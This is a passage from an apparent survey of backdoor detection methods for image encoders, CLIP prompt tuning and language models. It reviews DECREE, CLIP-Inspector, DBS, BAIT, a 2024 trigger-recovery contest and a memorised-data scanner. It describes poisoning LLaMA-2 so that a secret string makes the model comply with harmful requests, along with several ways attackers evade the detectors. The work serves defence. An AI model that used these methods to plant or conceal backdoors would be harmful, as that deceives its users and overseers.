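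Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It found 330 of the backdoors and raised two false alarms. The three it missed were in CLIP encoders whose target was a caption. Several captions can describe the same thing, so the attack pulls the images towards several nearby points instead of one. A DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds, while a Neural Cleanse scan took minutes and first required more than an hour of training a classifier to scan. DECREE also worked with images from a different dataset than the encoder's training data.

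An attacker who knows the method can train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. In one test, this raised the ratio to 0.14, enough to escape detection, but the attack's success rate in a classifier built on the encoder fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues also found that DECREE may miss triggers that cover the whole image. DECREE is still used as a reference detector. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, applies it with the same threshold of 0.1.

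### CLIP-Inspector: success at a fixed size

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a truck", one for each class, and picks the class whose caption is most similar. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task without changing either encoder. In a common version, a small added network uses the image to produce a few extra tokens for the captions.

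A company that tunes CLIP for customers could hide a backdoor in this small network. The trigger barely moves the image's embedding, but it makes the network shift the captions' embeddings until the image matches the attacker's class. DECREE cannot detect this backdoor because both encoders are clean.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for one additive perturbation δ per class. For class *c*, they maximise the average of

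s_c(x + δ) − the highest s_k(x + δ) among the other classes

where s_k is the similarity between the image and the caption for class *k*. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255, or four brightness levels. The images are 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the model's classes, and the search takes only 32 steps per class.

CLIP-Inspector fixes the perturbation size and compares success rates, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and compares mask sizes. In the earlier example with the score *a* + 20*τ*, suppose a perturbation may change each of the two numbers by at most 0.2. It can raise the score towards A by 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.2, which moves 55% of the B images if they lie evenly between *a* = −6 and *a* = −2. It can lower the score towards B by only 0.2, which moves no images.

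The search doesn't need to find the smallest perturbation, but the limit has to suit the trigger. With a limit of 0.05, no images would move in either direction, and with a limit of 7, all of them would.

For each class, CLIP-Inspector measures the perturbation's success rate on other unrelated images. It also measures the average loss during the search, which is low if the class was easy to reach. It converts both to standard deviations from their means across classes, then subtracts the loss from the success rate. It reports a backdoor if the highest result is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

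Jindal and colleagues tested 10 clean and 40 backdoored models, covering 10 datasets and 4 attacks. Pixel Backdoor, one of the baselines, searches for a trigger that changes as few pixels as possible.

| Method | AUC | Target class identified, of 40 | Other classes wrongly flagged | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
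| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. Its penalty on the mask favours strong changes to a few pixels, while most of these triggers spread faint changes over the whole image. The test suits CLIP-Inspector in one respect, because the attack designed for prompt tuning limits its trigger to 4/255, the same limit CLIP-Inspector uses. But CLIP-Inspector also did well on the other attacks, identifying the target in all ten models with blended-picture triggers and in eight of the ten with warping triggers.

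It misclassified three of the 50 models, one clean and two backdoored. All three errors occurred on datasets where the models were inaccurate, such as one of aircraft types. Most of the tests used 50 candidate classes. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would flag about two thirds of clean models by chance. It flagged only one of the ten clean models, so their scores evidently have short tails, but ten models are too few to know whether this holds elsewhere. Jindal and colleagues always included the true target among the candidates, whereas a defender would have to search every class.

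Jindal and colleagues then tried an attack that trains the model to ignore slightly altered versions of the trigger. This made the recovered triggers about 20% less successful, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors. The attack also weakened the real trigger by 30% to 40%. With some labelled images, they could use the recovered triggers for unlearning, which reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 6% without lowering accuracy.

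### Why gradients do not apply directly to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding in a table and computes everything else from those embeddings. A trigger search can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it has to replace one token with another. The gradient shows how the output would change if an embedding moved a little, but the new embedding usually doesn't match any token. Trying every combination is infeasible. BERT, a widely used text model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 2.6 × 10²² five-token sequences.

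One solution is to use the gradient only as a guide. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for token sequences that produce a chosen prediction when added to any input. Their method, UAT, uses the gradient to estimate which real tokens would help most, then switches to those. The estimate can be wrong because swapping a token is a large change, and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

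Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, relax the problem instead. Their method, DBS, represents each position in the trigger by a weighted mix of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. The weight of token *j* is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

The numbers *w* are continuous, so a gradient search can adjust them. The temperature λ controls how even the weights are. With three tokens and *w* = (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token has a weight of about 0.993, so the mix is close to a single real token.

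A search that stays at a high temperature finds mixes that work on clean models too, because training never taught the model how to respond to them. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work either, since the search gets stuck on real tokens that have little effect. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually:

1. Adjust *w* for a number of steps to make the model predict the class under test.
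2. If the loss is low enough, halve the temperature.
3. If not, raise the temperature up to fivefold and add random noise to *w*.
4. Repeat, and keep the best result in which every position has settled on one token.

Step 3 is possible because a planted trigger should have a very low loss at any temperature. A search stuck at a higher loss must therefore be in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues compared DBS with three other searches on test models from TrojAI. The table shows the share of models classified correctly:

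| Task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Recognising names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Answering questions | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% |

ASCC also mixes embeddings, but it does not lower the temperature in stages. DBS even detected backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, with 95% accuracy, or by a pattern of replacing words with synonyms, with 100% accuracy, on 40 models each. It was less accurate, at 87.5%, when the attacker had trained the model to respond only to the complete trigger.

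### Why length is a weak signal

DBS uses the loss, rather than the trigger's size, to decide whether a model is backdoored. The obvious measure of a text trigger's size is its number of tokens, but this takes only a few small values, so classes often tie. If the smallest trigger has three tokens for most classes, the median absolute deviation is zero and the anomaly index is undefined. Many text classifiers also have only two classes, which is too few for an outlier test.

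Short sequences can also change a clean model's output. Wallace and colleagues found some that reduced one such model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where one sentence follows from another. The cause can be an ordinary feature of the class, as with natural backdoors in images. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review towards "positive" for good reason. A detector has to exclude such words, or it will mistake them for triggers.

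Text searches therefore usually fix the length of the trigger and measure how well the trigger works, much as CLIP-Inspector does with pixels. This makes the detection threshold harder to set. Shen and colleagues chose theirs using a quarter of the TrojAI training models, so a defender needs example models for the same task.

### The 2024 competition on language models

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to recover triggers from generative models. They trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They also poisoned 25% of the training data so that each model would comply with any request containing its own secret string. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores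 to more harmful ones.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table gives the total over the five models, and how much of the planted strings' effect each entry achieved:

| Strings | Total score | Share of the planted strings' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 | 84% |
| Winning team | −33.4 | 91% |
| Planted strings | −37.7 | 100% |

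The second-placed team recovered one planted string exactly and another except for its last character. In the first case, the winners found a string that shared no token with the planted one and worked better, scoring −7.1 compared with −5.2. As with images, a strong effect therefore does not prove that a defender has found the attacker's trigger.

Both of these teams exploited the fact that the five models came from the same original, an advantage most defenders don't have. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training changes their embeddings more. By comparing the models' embedding tables, the winners cut 32,001 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. They could then search by replacing one random token at a time. The third-placed team relied on a genetic algorithm with help from gradients.

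The organisers had also revealed that some of the strings were readable English, which helped the second-placed team guess missing parts. The contestants knew that all five models had backdoors, so the results show how well people can recover triggers but not how well they can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

### BAIT: inverting the output instead of the trigger

The contestants knew what the backdoors did, but a defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and target together. With four search methods, the loss oscillated and ended at about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

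BAIT therefore searches for the target instead of the trigger. A language model generates text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If the target's wording occurs only in the poisoned data, a training response that starts with the target's first words almost certainly comes from a poisoned example. The model learns to follow those words with the rest of the target, whether or not the trigger is present.

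Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the complete target of *m* tokens when the trigger is present. Given any prompt followed by the first *t* − 1 target tokens, the probability of the next one is at least about

α^((t+1)/m)

The full formula also includes the share of poisoned data and the vocabulary size, but these hardly matter when the vocabulary is large. For α = 0.8 and ten tokens, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the last. It gives no guarantee for the first token, so BAIT has to try them all:

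1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it after each of 20 harmless prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, and add the most likely token to all of them.
3. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, but give up early if the model is very unsure how to continue.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the highest average for any starting token exceeds 0.9, report a backdoor.

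Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of a token's average probability. In one model, the correct second token had a probability of 0.68 when averaged over hundreds of prompts, but estimates from 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. When several tokens seem plausible, BAIT therefore looks one step ahead for each of the top five.

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across eight groups of openly available models, while five trigger searches adapted to the same task averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. DBS was the best of these five, but it had been more accurate on classifiers with a short list of possible targets. BAIT needs only output probabilities, and it also identified three backdoored OpenAI models through the company's online service. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies, rising from 290 seconds for 32,000 tokens to 2,395 seconds for 256,000.

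An attacker can weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary responses. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to get below the threshold. The model then performed a third worse on ordinary prompts and produced the target for 10% of prompts without the trigger.

BAIT depends on a target with fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) argues that this makes it ineffective for code, where the flaw an attacker plants can take many forms. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors that respond to the length of the input rather than to particular words. In an AAAI paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a related signal in the output, having found that backdoored language models generate their target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

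### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

A scanner from Microsoft returns to the trigger but doesn't search for it with gradients. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and that a defender can get the models to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
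2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. Cut these into short token sequences, place each before a few ordinary questions, and rank the sequences by their effect on the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best changes the model's answers substantially.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. Attention from the question to the trigger is low, as if the model processed the two separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable and differs from its answer to the question alone.

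Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor makes them repeat a fixed phrase. It also detected five of the six trained to write insecure code, which BAIT cannot handle. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true rate could still be as high as 25%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on models with a fixed phrase:

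| Models | Number | Detected by BAIT | Detected by the Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. It often gave other strings a higher score than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

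Recovered triggers could work without being exact. In the smallest models, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors in language models. This tolerance for inexact triggers makes detection easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

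The scanner also needs a trigger that the model can repeat word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a way of talking about a subject, with no fixed wording. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

For such triggers, some researchers have returned to a kind of universal perturbation, but apply it inside the network. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, describes a search for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that produces the backdoor's behaviour when added to the model's internal activations. The researchers then compare this vector with known internal features to work out what the trigger means. The method identified the triggers of simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more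 realistic settings.
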